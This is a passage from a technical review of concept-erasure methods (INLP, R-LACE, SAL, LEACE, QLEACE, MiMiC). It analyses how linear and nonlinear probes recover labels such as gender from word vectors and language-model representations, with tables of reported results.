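Labels have been much easier to recover from real representations than that. The first tests used GloVe, a table that gives each English word a fixed vector of 300 numbers, learned from which words occur near each other. Between 2020 and 2022, four papers erased gender from these vectors: the INLP paper, the R-LACE paper, the SAL paper by Shao and colleagues, and *Kernelized Concept Erasure* by Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022).

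All four use nearly the same word list. Starting from the most common words, the researchers measured how far each word's vector lies along the direction from "she" to "he". They labelled the 7,500 words farthest toward "he" male and the 7,500 farthest toward "she" female, and kept 30% for testing. A linear probe on the unedited vectors is 100% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing.

| Eraser | Linear probe (%) | Nonlinear probes (%) | Equal class means? |
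|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, 35 rounds | 49.3 | MLP 85.0; RBF kernel near 50 | Not reported |
| R-LACE, 1 dimension | about 50 | MLP and RBF kernel above 90 | Not reported, probably close |
| SAL, 2 directions | 50.2 | Polynomial and RBF kernels still predict gender | Yes, on the fitting words |
| R-LACE, applied through a neural network | 54 | MLP 97; polynomial, RBF and Laplace kernels 93–98 | Not reported, doubtful |

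(RBF, for radial basis function, is another name for the Gaussian kernel.)

### Gender in GloVe vectors

In each INLP round, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) to separate the male words, the female words and 7,500 neutral ones. Each SVM had three weight vectors, one per class, so 35 rounds could remove up to 105 of the 300 dimensions. An MLP with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, a leakage of about 35 points.

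Other checks on the same vectors gave mixed results. K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points without seeing labels, originally split the words exactly by gender. After INLP, the agreement between its two clusters and the gender labels was 0.31% on a scale from 0 to 100%. But a second check, on a list of professions, changed much less. It correlated each word's original he–she position with the share of its 100 nearest neighbours that had started out on one side, and the correlation fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. The researchers point out that topic alone can cause this. For example, "chemist" stays close to other science words, many of which were originally on the male side.

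The words are labeled by which end of the he–she direction they came from, not by anyone's judgment of whether they are male or female, so the initial 100% accuracy of linear probes is guaranteed by construction.

This construction also makes the nonlinear results more informative than they look. Let $s$ be a word's position along the he–she direction, and suppose that all the word vectors together followed one Gaussian distribution. After centring, each vector would then split into two parts,

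$$x = c\,s + r,$$

where $c$ is a fixed vector and $r$ is independent of $s$. The two class means would differ only along $c$. Any linear edit that equalised them would therefore send $c$ to zero and leave only a function of $r$, which contains no information about the label. Under that assumption, equal means would be enough for nonlinear guardedness. When a nonlinear probe succeeds on this word list after exact mean matching, the word vectors can't be jointly Gaussian.

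The paper gives only accuracies, so it is unclear whether INLP reached equal means here. A remaining difference in means is unlikely to account for most of the 85%, because the linear probe could have used it too and got only 49.3%. But that probe was a regularised SVM, which can fail to use a mean difference along a direction where the vectors vary very little.

When Ravfogel and colleagues deleted one dimension with R-LACE, linear accuracy fell to almost 50%, whereas INLP had not reached majority accuracy after deleting 20. An SVM with an RBF kernel and an MLP with 128 hidden units both still predicted gender with more than 90% accuracy after R-LACE. Accuracy after INLP was somewhat lower, at 85%, perhaps because INLP deleted many more dimensions and removed some of the nonlinear signal with them. The two papers may also have trained their MLPs differently.

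SAL offers the cleanest test of the four because deleting every direction that covaries with the label makes the class means equal on the words used for fitting. A two-class label has at most two such directions, however one encodes it. Shao and colleagues found that deleting one direction left linear accuracy unchanged and that deleting the second reduced it to 50.2%. SVMs with polynomial and RBF kernels still predicted gender, even after 30 directions had been deleted. The other 28 do not covary with the label, so there was little reason to expect that deleting them would help.

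Shao and colleagues specify the polynomial kernel $(1+x^\top x')^2$, so this SVM is an explicit quadratic probe, and the only one in these papers tested after a purely linear erasure. They plot its accuracies without listing them, but they do list results for kSAL, a version of SAL that deletes directions in the kernel's feature space. Before the edit, the quadratic SVM was 99.9% accurate and the RBF SVM 95.7%. After kSAL deleted two directions, they scored 44.5% and 50.2%. However, each probe used the same kernel as the eraser, and kSAL leaves the data in feature space instead of returning an edited word vector.

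An MLP got 85% accuracy on new words from INLP's vectors, so the label information was still there. An RBF-kernel SVM must have missed it, because a footnote in the INLP paper reports that one did no better than chance after INLP, and a footnote by Shao and colleagues also reports low accuracy. The results of *Kernelized Concept Erasure* suggest how this can happen.

### Kernelized Concept Erasure

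Ravfogel and colleagues wanted to apply R-LACE's adversarial training of an eraser against a classifier to nonlinear features. A kernel $\kappa(x,x')$ is the inner product $\Phi(x)^\top\Phi(x')$ of two feature vectors that are longer than $x$ and $x'$. For a quadratic kernel with a positive constant, these feature vectors contain the same terms as a quadratic probe. Deleting a direction in their space can remove information about the label that is encoded nonlinearly in $x$.

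The R-LACE game uses its inputs only through inner products, so one can replace every inner product with a kernel. The exact version takes on the order of $N^4$ operations for $N$ examples, which limits it to a few hundred examples. The researchers therefore used the Nyström method, which builds a shorter feature vector $\tilde\Phi(x)$, here with 1,024 entries, whose inner products approximate the kernel. They ran R-LACE on these features, and the final projection $P$ deletes one dimension of the feature space. A linear classifier on the edited features was 50.59% accurate, against a majority baseline of 50.58%.

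Most applications need an edited word vector, not an edited feature vector, and the way back is difficult. Take a single number $x=2$ with the features $x$ and $x^2$, which are 2 and 4. Deleting the second feature leaves 2 and 0, but no number equals 2 and has a square of 0. The best one can do is find a vector whose features come close to the edited ones. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a neural network $f$ for this, with two hidden layers, to minimise

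$$\big\lVert P\tilde\Phi(x)-\tilde\Phi(f(x))\big\rVert^2+\big\lVert (I-P)\,\tilde\Phi(f(x))\big\rVert^2.$$

The first term rewards a match with the edited features, and the second penalises any remaining component in the deleted direction. The squared error averaged 1.8% of the target's squared length and ranged from 0.45% to 7.9%.

They then trained new probes on the vectors $f(x)$. When the probe used the same kernel and settings as the eraser, average accuracy was 59% for polynomial kernels, 69% for RBF kernels and 75% for Laplace kernels, which resemble RBF kernels but use the sum of absolute differences as the distance. These averages are well above the 50.59% measured in feature space, so mapping back from feature space removed much of the protection.

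Probes with other kernels, or with other settings of the same kernel, did much better:

| Kernel used for erasure | Polynomial probe (%) | RBF probe (%) | Laplace probe (%) | Linear probe (%) | Sigmoid probe (%) | MLP probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98 | 96 | 93 | 54 | 49 | 97 |
| Polynomial | 98 | 96 | 93 | 55 | 49 | 97 |
| RBF | 98 | 96 | 93 | 59 | 49 | 97 |
| Laplace | 98 | 96 | 94 | 61 | 49 | 97 |
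| Sigmoid | 98 | 93 | 89 | 65 | 49 | 97 |

Mixtures of kernels gave no better protection. According to the paper's introduction, a kernel classifier exceeds 99% accuracy after linear erasure, but the accuracies in the linear kernel's row range from 93% to 98%. The 99% matches the accuracy reported for unedited vectors.

The researchers used the network $f$ to produce even the linear row's vectors, so that row does not describe a purely linear edit. A network that receives the whole original vector can leave small traces of gender in its errors, and a strong probe may find them. The linear probe also scores 54%, a few points above the baseline, so it is doubtful that the means are equal. For both reasons, this row is weaker evidence about mean-matching erasure than the SAL result.

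The sigmoid probes' 49% is the score a probe would get by assigning all 4,500 test words to the slightly rarer class, so it does not indicate protection either.

### Why the protection did not transfer

Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the results in the table to differences between feature spaces. Changing the kernel, or even its settings, changes the features, so a direction that separates the classes in one space may not capture all the information that a probe with another kernel can use. This is a good explanation when an RBF probe is applied after quadratic erasure, because the RBF features include moments of every order.

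A mismatch between the eraser's kernel and the probe's does not explain the probe's success when both kernels are cubic. A cubic kernel $(\gamma\,x^\top x'+\alpha)^3$ with positive $\alpha$ contains every product of up to three coordinates, and changing $\gamma$ or $\alpha$ only rescales those products. An exact erasure, carried back to the original space, would therefore make all moments up to the third equal across classes, and no cubic probe could achieve a lower cross-entropy than guessing. Half of the polynomial erasers were cubic, as was the polynomial probe in the transfer test, yet that probe reached 98% accuracy after every cubic eraser.

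The erasure must therefore have been incomplete. One reason is that the approximation's 1,024 features can't represent the roughly 4.6 million features of a cubic kernel on 300 coordinates, or even the 45,451 of a quadratic one. The other is that the method maps the representations back to the original space.

The settings point to a further problem. In the transfer test, the polynomial, RBF and Laplace probes all had a larger $\gamma$ than any eraser of the same type. For unit-length vectors, one can expand the polynomial and RBF kernels in powers of the inner product $t=x^\top x'$. The coefficient of $t^2$ determines how strongly the squares and pairwise products of the coordinates count. For a quadratic kernel $(\gamma t+\alpha)^2$ it is $\gamma^2$, for a cubic kernel $3\alpha\gamma^2$, and for an RBF kernel $2\gamma^2e^{-2\gamma}$. Sorting the paper's results by this coefficient gives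 a striking pattern:

| Probe | Coefficient of $t^2$ | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, $\gamma=0.1$ | 0.010 | 49 |
| RBF, $\gamma=0.1$ | 0.016 | 49 |
| Quadratic, $\gamma=0.15$ | 0.023 | 54–56 |
| Cubic, $\gamma=0.1$, $\alpha=0.8$ | 0.024 | 53 |
| Cubic, $\gamma=0.1$, $\alpha=1$ | 0.030 | 65 |
| RBF, $\gamma=0.15$ | 0.033 | 68 |
| Cubic, $\gamma=0.1$, $\alpha=1.2$ | 0.036 | 72 |
| RBF, $\gamma=0.2$ | 0.054 | 89 |
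| Cubic, $\gamma=0.15$, $\alpha=0.8$ | 0.054 | 88 |
| Cubic, $\gamma=0.15$, $\alpha=1.2$ | 0.081 | 93 |
| RBF, $\gamma=0.3$ (transfer test) | 0.099 | 96 |
| Cubic, $\gamma=0.5$, $\alpha=0.3$ (transfer test) | 0.225 | 98 |

In every row except the last two, the probe had exactly the kernel that the eraser was supposed to guard against. Accuracy still rises almost steadily with the coefficient, and kernels of different types with similar coefficients get similar accuracies. (The edited vectors are only approximately of unit length, so the coefficients for RBF kernels are approximate.)

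Regularisation can explain this. SVM training penalises large weights, but an SVM needs large weights to use small-scale features. With a small $\gamma$, the quadratic features are so small that the SVM behaves almost like a linear probe. The low accuracies at the top of the table may therefore reflect weak probes rather than successful erasure. Running the RBF probe with $\gamma=0.1$ on vectors edited with the linear kernel would settle this. If it also scored 49%, the nonlinear part of the erasure would have had no measurable effect. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

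Its word-association test supports the same conclusion. The test measures how much more strongly male names are associated with science words over art words than female names are. The score fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 for all kernels, including the linear one.

An RBF probe with an unsuitable width could also explain the results in the two footnotes on INLP. In the table, doubling $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises an RBF probe's score from 49% to 89%.

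The pattern also suggests that squares and pairwise products, and therefore differences between the class covariances, carry much of the gender signal in these vectors. This is only weak evidence, because the paper did not test a quadratic probe with a suitable scale. The purely quadratic probes it tested had coefficients of at most 0.023, and none scored above 56%.

### Biographies and tweets

GloVe gives a word the same vector in every sentence, so it is a poor proxy for the thirteen language models that Avitan and colleagues probed. The older papers report little about nonlinear recovery from such models. The R-LACE paper does not name a nonlinear probe used after erasure on the BERT biographies. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* reports that an RBF version of its method reduced profession accuracy from 76.9% to 74.2%, but does not report gender accuracy.

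The R-LACE paper compares its method with adversarial training. Ravfogel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict professions while making a gender classifier fail. The classifier's accuracy fell below 55% during training, but new classifiers trained afterwards on the resulting vectors recovered gender with more than 99% accuracy.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested INLP among other baselines in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. They erased gender from the biographies and race from two sets of tweets, tried several nonlinear probes on each edited representation and kept the highest accuracy. They plot the results for each baseline but give numbers only for the best one. With BERT fine-tuned for the task, the best baseline left leakage of 14 points for gender, and 12 and 13 points for race on the two sets of tweets. Without fine-tuning, it left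 8 points for gender, and 12 and 9 for race.

If the paper's "best" result means the one with the lowest leakage, INLP left at least that much. INLP did about as well on vectors from a small Llama model as on those from BERT, but worse on vectors from GPT-2. The paper does not report whether INLP equalised the class means, so some of the leakage could come from remaining differences between them.

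The tweets come from a benchmark often called DIAL. Each tweet has a race label, which is the concept to erase, and a sentiment label (happy or sad, derived from emojis), which should still be predictable afterward. The race label is indirect because it relies on the demographics of the neighbourhoods where users live, as Shao and colleagues explain. None of these papers tries to erase sentiment, so their results don't show how well it survives a linear eraser when it is the target.

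### What the results imply for LEACE

The GloVe experiments predate LEACE, and Akbari and colleagues do not use it as a baseline. Some of the results still apply to LEACE because, with a binary label, it removes only one dimension. Two vectors have the same LEACE output exactly when they differ by a multiple of $\delta$, the difference between the class means.

The matrix $A$ of any other linear edit that equalises the means must also send $\delta$ to zero, so two vectors with the same LEACE output also have the same $Ax$. This makes $Ax$ a linear function of the LEACE output. Any label information that a probe finds in $Ax$ must therefore also be in the LEACE output, and a quadratic or MLP probe can absorb the linear map into its weights. In practice, regularisation and training can still produce different accuracies.

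SAL with two directions deleted is an edit of this kind, so LEACE fitted to the same words would leave at least as much gender information in GloVe as the kernel probes found after SAL. The argument applies only approximately to R-LACE, because the direction it deletes may not be exactly $\delta$.

The same reasoning gives lower bounds on what nonlinear probes recover after LEACE on more realistic data. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) compares its eraser, LEOPARD, mainly with two other nonlinear methods and lists no result for LEACE alone in that comparison. But one version of LEOPARD applies a LEACE projection, then a second linear projection that removes many more dimensions. The output is therefore a linear function of what LEACE leaves, and the output's class means are equal on the training data.

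| Erased label | MLP before erasure (%) | Dimensions kept | MLP after both projections (%) | Baseline (%) | Leakage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, biographies | 99.4 | 150 | 55.9 | 53.5 | +2.4 |
| Race, tweets | 88.0 | 15 | 57.2 | 50.0 | +7.2 |

When LEOPARD kept only fifteen dimensions and the class means were equal, an MLP could still predict race seven points better than guessing. A well-trained probe must be able to recover at least this much after LEACE alone, and probably considerably more, because the labels became steadily easier to recover as LEOPARD kept more dimensions.

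## Methods that make the class covariances equal

If an eraser makes the class covariances equal as well as the means, no quadratic probe can achieve a lower cross-entropy than guessing. This follows from the polynomial version of the equal-means theorem. Quirke and Belrose derived QLEACE (quadratic LEACE), which matches both exactly, and two approximate alternatives. Some image classifiers they trained on QLEACE's output reached a lower loss than when trained on the unedited images.

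### QLEACE

The theorem requires all classes to have the same mean and covariance matrix, but these can take any values. QLEACE uses the mean and covariance that minimize the mean squared distance between the original and edited data. Let class $i$ make up a fraction $\lambda_i$ of the data, with mean $m_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$, all estimated from labelled examples. The shared mean is then the overall mean, $\bar m = \sum_i \lambda_i m_i$.

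The shared covariance comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another as cheaply as possible. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest mean squared distance that points must travel to turn one into the other. The *Wasserstein barycenter* of several distributions is the distribution with the lowest weighted average of squared distances to them. For Gaussian classes with invertible covariances, the barycenter is also Gaussian, and its covariance $S$ is the only positive definite solution of

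$$S = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(S^{1/2}\,\Sigma_i\,S^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}.$$

This equation can be derived from the optimal transport map from a Gaussian with covariance $S$ to one with covariance $\Sigma_i$, which is $S^{-1/2}(S^{1/2}\Sigma_iS^{1/2})^{1/2}S^{-1/2}$. At the barycenter, the weighted average of these maps over the classes must be the identity, because otherwise applying the average map to the Gaussian with covariance $S$ would bring it closer to the classes on average. Multiplying this condition by $S^{1/2}$ on the left and right gives the equation.

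Because $S$ appears on both sides, one usually has to solve for it by iteration. Quirke and Belrose use the method from *A fixed-point approach to barycenters in Wasserstein space* (Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues, 2015). It starts from a guess for $S$, averages the maps from that guess to each class, applies the average map to the guess and repeats. The method converged quickly in their simulations.

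QLEACE then moves each class to the shared mean and covariance by its own map:

$$T_i(x) = \Sigma_i^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_i^{1/2}\,S\,\Sigma_i^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_i^{-1/2}\,(x-m_i) + \bar m.$$

Multiplying $\Sigma_i$ by this matrix on both sides gives $S$, so every class ends up with the same covariance. Many other matrices also do this, since one can always add a rotation, but this one moves the points least. Even if the classes are not Gaussian, any edit that gives them all a common mean and covariance moves the data at least as far on average as QLEACE does.

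In one dimension the equation has a simple solution. Take $N(0,1)$ and $N(0,4)$ again, with equally common classes. The shared variance $s$ must satisfy

$$s = \tfrac12\sqrt{s\cdot 1} + \tfrac12\sqrt{s\cdot 4} = \tfrac32\sqrt{s},$$

so the shared standard deviation is 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. QLEACE multiplies every member of A by 1.5 and every member of B by 0.75. The mean squared change is 0.25 in each class. With any other shared standard deviation $t$, the overall cost would be $0.25+(t-1.5)^2$.

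After the edit, the two classes have the same Gaussian distribution, so no probe can do better than guessing, including the quadratic rule that was right 66% of the time before. QLEACE therefore achieves nonlinear guardedness for Gaussian classes with known means and covariances.

The same averaging works in higher dimensions if the class covariances have the same eigenvectors. *Multi-Source Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Graph Learning* (2026) shows that the barycenter's standard deviation along each eigenvector is then the weighted average of the classes' standard deviations. For example, suppose two coordinates have variance 1 in both classes, with correlation $+0.6$ in A and $-0.6$ in B. The variances along the two diagonals of the plane are then 1.6 and 0.4 in A, and 0.4 and 1.6 in B. The barycenter's variance is 0.9 in every direction, so QLEACE scales each class by 0.75 along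 the diagonal where its variance is 1.6 and by 1.5 along the other.

QLEACE equalises the sample covariances of the classes, but the true covariances can still differ. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so each class covariance has about 4.7 million distinct entries, estimated from 5,000 training images. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) therefore applied a shrinkage correction to their covariance estimates when they used the same transport map on images in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*.

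### How a class-specific map can add label information

LEACE applies one map to every input. QLEACE must know an input's label to choose the right map, and the choice can leave a trace in the output. Here is a small example with two equally common classes, each taking the values $-1$, 0 and $+1$:

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Probability of each of $-1$ and $+1$ | 0.18 | 0.32 |
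| Standard deviation before | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| QLEACE multiplies by | 1.167 | 0.875 |
| Nonzero values after | ±1.167 | ±0.875 |
| Standard deviation after | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Before the edit, the best rule is to guess A for 0 and B for any other value, which is right 64% of the time. After the edit, each nonzero value occurs in only one class, so guessing A for 0 and the matching class for any other value is right 82% of the time. The mutual information between the value and the label rises from 0.06 bits to 0.53.

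QLEACE has made the means and variances of the two classes equal, as intended, but the classes now differ in higher moments. For example, the average fourth power is 0.67 in A and 0.38 in B. QLEACE can therefore add class information, as the label-dependent version of LEACE did.

For images, Quirke and Belrose explain this geometrically. Pixel values have a fixed range, so all images lie inside a cube with one dimension per pixel value. QLEACE maps this cube to a differently skewed box for each class. A network could in principle recover the label by undoing each class's map and checking which result has all its pixel values in range.

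Language models' representations are not confined to such a box, but many pass through layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a fixed length and then applies a fixed scale and shift to each coordinate. The resulting vectors lie very close to the surface of an ellipsoid that is the same for both classes. Class-specific maps would send the classes to two different ellipsoids. If $q_A(x)=0$ is the quadratic equation of A's new surface, the degree-four score $q_A(x)^2$ is zero throughout A and positive for almost all of B. So QLEACE could make the label readable from these representations too, though how easily a trained probe would recover the label depends on how much the two ellipsoids differ.

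An edit can add information about the label only if the original data left the label uncertain. Good classifiers already label almost every CIFAR-10 image correctly, so those images contain nearly all the class information there is. QLEACE can still add another encoding of the label that some networks learn more easily. Even an edit that adds no information can make the label easier to learn, because mutual information does not measure how difficult the label is to extract.

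EleutherAI suspects that label-dependent edits are most useful on the activations of a frozen model, which cannot adapt to the traces these edits leave. A nonlinear probe trained after erasure can adapt to them, so an MLP probe that succeeds on QLEACE's output may be using either higher moments of the original representations or traces of the edit.

### Two alternatives to class-specific maps

ALF-QLEACE (approximate label-free QLEACE) avoids the problem by applying the same edit to every input. It first runs LEACE and then deletes directions in which the class covariances differ most. Let $\bar\Sigma$ be the average class covariance. The procedure has four steps:

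1. For each class, compute $D_i = \Sigma_i - \bar\Sigma$.
2. Find the class whose $D_i$ has the largest singular value.
3. Delete the corresponding singular direction from all the data.
4. Recompute the covariances and repeat as often as desired.

Like LEACE, ALF-QLEACE cannot add label information. It makes the class covariances more alike, but they generally still differ. Avitan and colleagues use a similar label-free projection, CovMatch, which deletes two directions at once.

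The direction that ALF-QLEACE deletes isn't always the best single choice, although Quirke and Belrose present it that way. In the example with correlations $+0.6$ and $-0.6$, the two diagonals have equally large singular values. Whichever one ALF-QLEACE deletes, the classes have variances of 1.6 and 0.4 along the other. Deleting the second coordinate instead would make the covariances equal, because the first has variance 1 in both classes. The singular direction is guaranteed to be best when a class's variance exceeds the average in every direction where they differ, or falls below it in every such direction. The example doesn't meet this condition because each class's variance is above the average along one diagonal and below it along the other.

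ALF-QLEACE also ranks directions by the absolute difference between the class variances, but a quadratic probe's success depends on their ratio. Suppose the class variances are 10 and 11 in one direction and 0.01 and 0.04 in another. ALF-QLEACE deletes the first direction and keeps the second, although the best rule for Gaussian classes gets only 51% accuracy from the first and 66% from the second.

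The other alternative edits the dataset directly. Quirke and Belrose started from the original images and used L-BFGS, a gradient-based optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of three quantities: the squared differences between the class means and the overall mean, the squared differences between the class covariances and the overall covariance, and the squared distance between the edited and original images. They tuned the weights until the images held almost no quadratic information about the label but stayed close to the originals. A sigmoid function kept pixel values in the allowed range, so all classes stayed within the same cube. The edited images remain easy for a person to recognise, whereas QLEACE and ALF-QLEACE made the images harder to recognise.

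This method produces an edited dataset but no function for erasing the label from new inputs. Quirke and Belrose list the absence of backfiring among its benefits, but that is an experimental result rather than a guarantee. The optimiser uses the labels to compute the class statistics, so an image's final pixels can depend on its label and, in principle, contain information about it.

One can also replace the label with a prediction. EleutherAI worked this out for the means in a method called free-form LEACE. If $f(x)=\mathbb{E}[Z\mid X=x]$ is the probability of class 1 given the representation, the smallest label-free edit that equalises two class means is

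$$r(x) = x - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)}{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))}\,\big(f(x)-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big).$$

This cannot add information, since $f$ depends only on $x$. However, one has to estimate $f$, for instance with a neural network, and how closely the means match depends on how accurate the estimate is.

### Image classifiers trained on the edited data

Quirke and Belrose tested the erasers on three image datasets: CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles), CIFARNet (introduced by Belrose and colleagues), and SVHN (digits cropped from photographs of house numbers). In each case, they edited the pixels to erase the image's class, then trained networks from scratch to predict that class. The results therefore measure how well whole image classifiers learn after erasure, and provide little direct evidence about how well a probe would do on a language model's representations.

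They trained MLPs and LeNets, which are small convolutional networks, on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 they also trained two modern architectures, the convolutional ConvNeXt V2 and the transformer-based Swin V2. They scored each combination by description length, which is longer when the class is harder to learn. They computed it as the area under the curve of validation loss against the number of training images, and averaged it over five random seeds.

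The paper lists exact figures for a version of CIFAR-10 in which every pixel coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset:

| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient-based | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

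These figures must be description lengths, not "increases" in description length as the caption calls them, because the first column is for the unedited data, which cannot show an increase over themselves. The increases are the differences from that column, which for the MLP are 1.35 with LEACE and 4.27 with QLEACE. The table has no units, but the figures are not average bits per label, since a uniform guess among ten classes takes only 3.32 bits per image. They are useful for comparing erasers within a row.

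LEACE made the class harder to learn in every row and in the other experiments. The effect was about the same size at different network widths and depths. Widening the networks beyond roughly 500 to 1,000 neurons did not reduce the description length, with or without LEACE.

QLEACE had a much larger effect than LEACE on the MLP and the LeNet. The MLP's description length of 11.41 varied by 0.00 between seeds, as it would if the network hardly improved on a constant guess. ConvNeXt's description length fell to a third of its original value, which means that it learned the classes far more easily from the edited images than from ordinary ones, even though the edited images had equal class means and covariances.

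The training curves for ConvNeXt and Swin show how this happens. Early in training, both networks had a higher loss on QLEACE's images than on images edited in any other way. After about 16 epochs (passes through the training data), the loss dropped sharply and ended below that of networks trained on unedited images. Swin's slow start raised its total loss more than the late gain lowered it, so its description length after QLEACE is still above the unedited 8.18, and that figure alone would not show the backfiring.

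This timing fits the evidence that networks learn to use means and covariances before higher moments. Some of that evidence comes from Belrose and colleagues, who edited images of one class to match the mean and covariance of another. Early in training, networks mostly assigned the edited images to the target class. A probe whose training stops early could therefore miss the backfiring.

QLEACE can backfire in simple networks as well as modern architectures. On CIFARNet, it did so in all MLPs with two or three layers, so whether a simple network can use the added information also depends on the dataset. The backfiring implies that QLEACE edited the validation images according to their true labels, because otherwise the traces would not have lowered the loss on them. This reduction would not carry over to new images with unknown labels.

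Gradient-based editing made learning harder for all four networks without backfiring. Its effect on the MLP was smaller than QLEACE's, and Quirke and Belrose take this as a sign that some quadratic information may have remained.

Although ALF-QLEACE includes LEACE as its first step, it increased description length by less than LEACE alone in most of the experiments. On the normalised images this happened for ConvNeXt and Swin, but Swin's figure varied by 1.20 and is hard to interpret. ConvNeXt learned slightly faster on the edited images than on unedited ones, even though the edit added no label information. Quirke and Belrose suspected that deleting the directions of highest variance partly normalises the data and so helps training. They normalised the pixels beforehand to test this, but the results were ambiguous. Normalising reversed the order of the two methods for the MLP but not for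 ConvNeXt.

In their conclusion, Quirke and Belrose attribute backfiring to all of their quadratic methods, but elsewhere they say that ALF-QLEACE cannot cause it and that gradient-based editing did not. The conclusion is accurate only if "backfiring" is defined more loosely to include any edit that makes learning easier. They advise using quadratic erasure with caution and treating LEACE as the reliable way to make a feature harder to learn.

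### Matching covariances to steer a model

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same formula for *steering* instead of erasure. Steering changes a model's representations so that they express a chosen value of a concept, such as non-toxic text. Erasing toxicity might leave a model unable to tell toxic text from harmless text, so it could produce more toxic text. The method therefore moves only the representations of a source class A and leaves those of the target class B unchanged.

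If only the means have to match, the smallest such edit adds the difference between the class means to every member of A. This is the usual *steering vector*. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) points out that it implicitly assumes equal class covariances. To match covariances as well, Singh and colleagues use

$$x' = \mu_B + \Sigma_A^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_A^{1/2}\,\Sigma_B\,\Sigma_A^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_A^{-1/2}\,(x-\mu_A)$$

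for members of A. They call this MiMiC, for minimally modified counterfactuals. It is QLEACE's map with B's mean and covariance as the destination in place of the barycenter's. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, it doubles every member of A and leaves B alone. The mean squared change over both classes is 0.5, twice that of QLEACE.

With true labels, MiMiC equalises the first two moments, so it gives the same protection against quadratic probes as QLEACE. But in deployment, inputs do not come with gender labels. In their experiments on the biographies, Singh and colleagues trained an MLP to predict gender, with 96.8% accuracy, and steered every representation that it classified as male. This edit depends only on the representation, so it cannot add gender information to new biographies. It also no longer matches the moments exactly, because the MLP misclassifies about 3% of people.

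They trained a logistic regression to predict profession from the edited vectors. For each profession, they measured the gap between the percentages of women and men in that profession whom it classified correctly. The table gives the root mean square of this gap over the 28 professions, with profession accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Unedited | LEACE | Mean matching | MiMiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
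| BERT base | 0.155 (79.9%) | 0.137 (79.7%) | 0.141 (79.7%) | 0.093 (78.5%) |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 (67.6%) | 0.093 (67.0%) | 0.094 (67.0%) | 0.070 (66.0%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.143 (78.6%) | 0.133 (79.5%) | 0.139 (79.7%) | 0.085 (78.3%) |

Covariances can affect even this linear classifier, because its decisions can differ between groups whose scores have the same mean but different spreads. MiMiC matches these spreads over the whole dataset but not within each profession, which may be one reason a gap remains.

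Singh and colleagues also prove that MiMiC removes *bias by neighbours* on average, meaning that the expected squared distance between two representations from the source class is no smaller than that between one representation from each class. This guarantee is weak because the expected squared distance depends only on each class's mean and total variance, so classes with very different shapes can satisfy it. They therefore also checked actual neighbours and found that, after MiMiC, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender label, close to the 50% expected for random pairs. These tests show weaker clustering and fairer decisions by a linear classifier, but they don't measure how well a new MLP probe could predict gender.

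On tweets labelled by dialect and sentiment, matching covariances as well as means reduced the sentiment classifier's bias by about as much as matching means alone. To reduce toxicity, Singh and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large at each generation step where its last hidden state was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. The share of continuations rated toxic fell from 25% to 16% with mean matching and to 9% with MiMiC. The text also became somewhat less predictable to a larger model, GPT-2 XL, whose perplexity on it rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with mean matching and to 30.7 with MiMiC. For such tasks, *MidSteer* (2026) switches one concept for another while limiting changes to the rest of the representation, instead of matching whole distributions.

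## Whether the recovered signal lies in covariances or higher moments

For language models, the most direct evidence comes from Avitan and colleagues, who erased three labels from the representations of thirteen models. They first applied LEACE, which equalises the class means, and then deleted the two directions in which the class covariances differ most. Mean leakage was 18.6 points after LEACE and 8.9 after both steps. The remaining leakage could still come from covariances, because two classes can differ in covariance along hundreds of directions and the second step deletes only two. The experiment therefore does not establish their claim that the two steps "exhaust 1st- and 2nd-moment concept signal", which would mean that whatever a probe still finds must lie in higher moments.

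### Thirteen language models and three labels

The models come from the Qwen2.5, Gemma, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families. For each model, X is the middle layer's vector, which has between 896 and 5,376 coordinates depending on the model. The labels are gender in the biographies, with profession as the control concept; safety in a collection of paired chatbot responses, with helpfulness as the control; and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe), with answer preference as the control.

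Avitan and colleagues paired each of 13 models with each of three labels, giving 39 settings. For each setting, they split 12,000 examples into 7,200 for training, 2,400 for validation and 2,400 for testing. They trained the probe, an MLP with 128 hidden units, for at most 200 steps.

They call the second erasure step CovMatch. It starts from the difference between the two class covariances after LEACE,

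$$\Delta\Sigma = \Sigma_+ - \Sigma_-.$$

If $e$ is an eigenvector of this matrix with length one, its eigenvalue $e^\top\Delta\Sigma\,e$ is the variance of one class along $e$ minus the variance of the other. CovMatch takes the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value and deletes them from every vector:

$$x' = x - e_1(e_1^\top x) - e_2(e_2^\top x).$$

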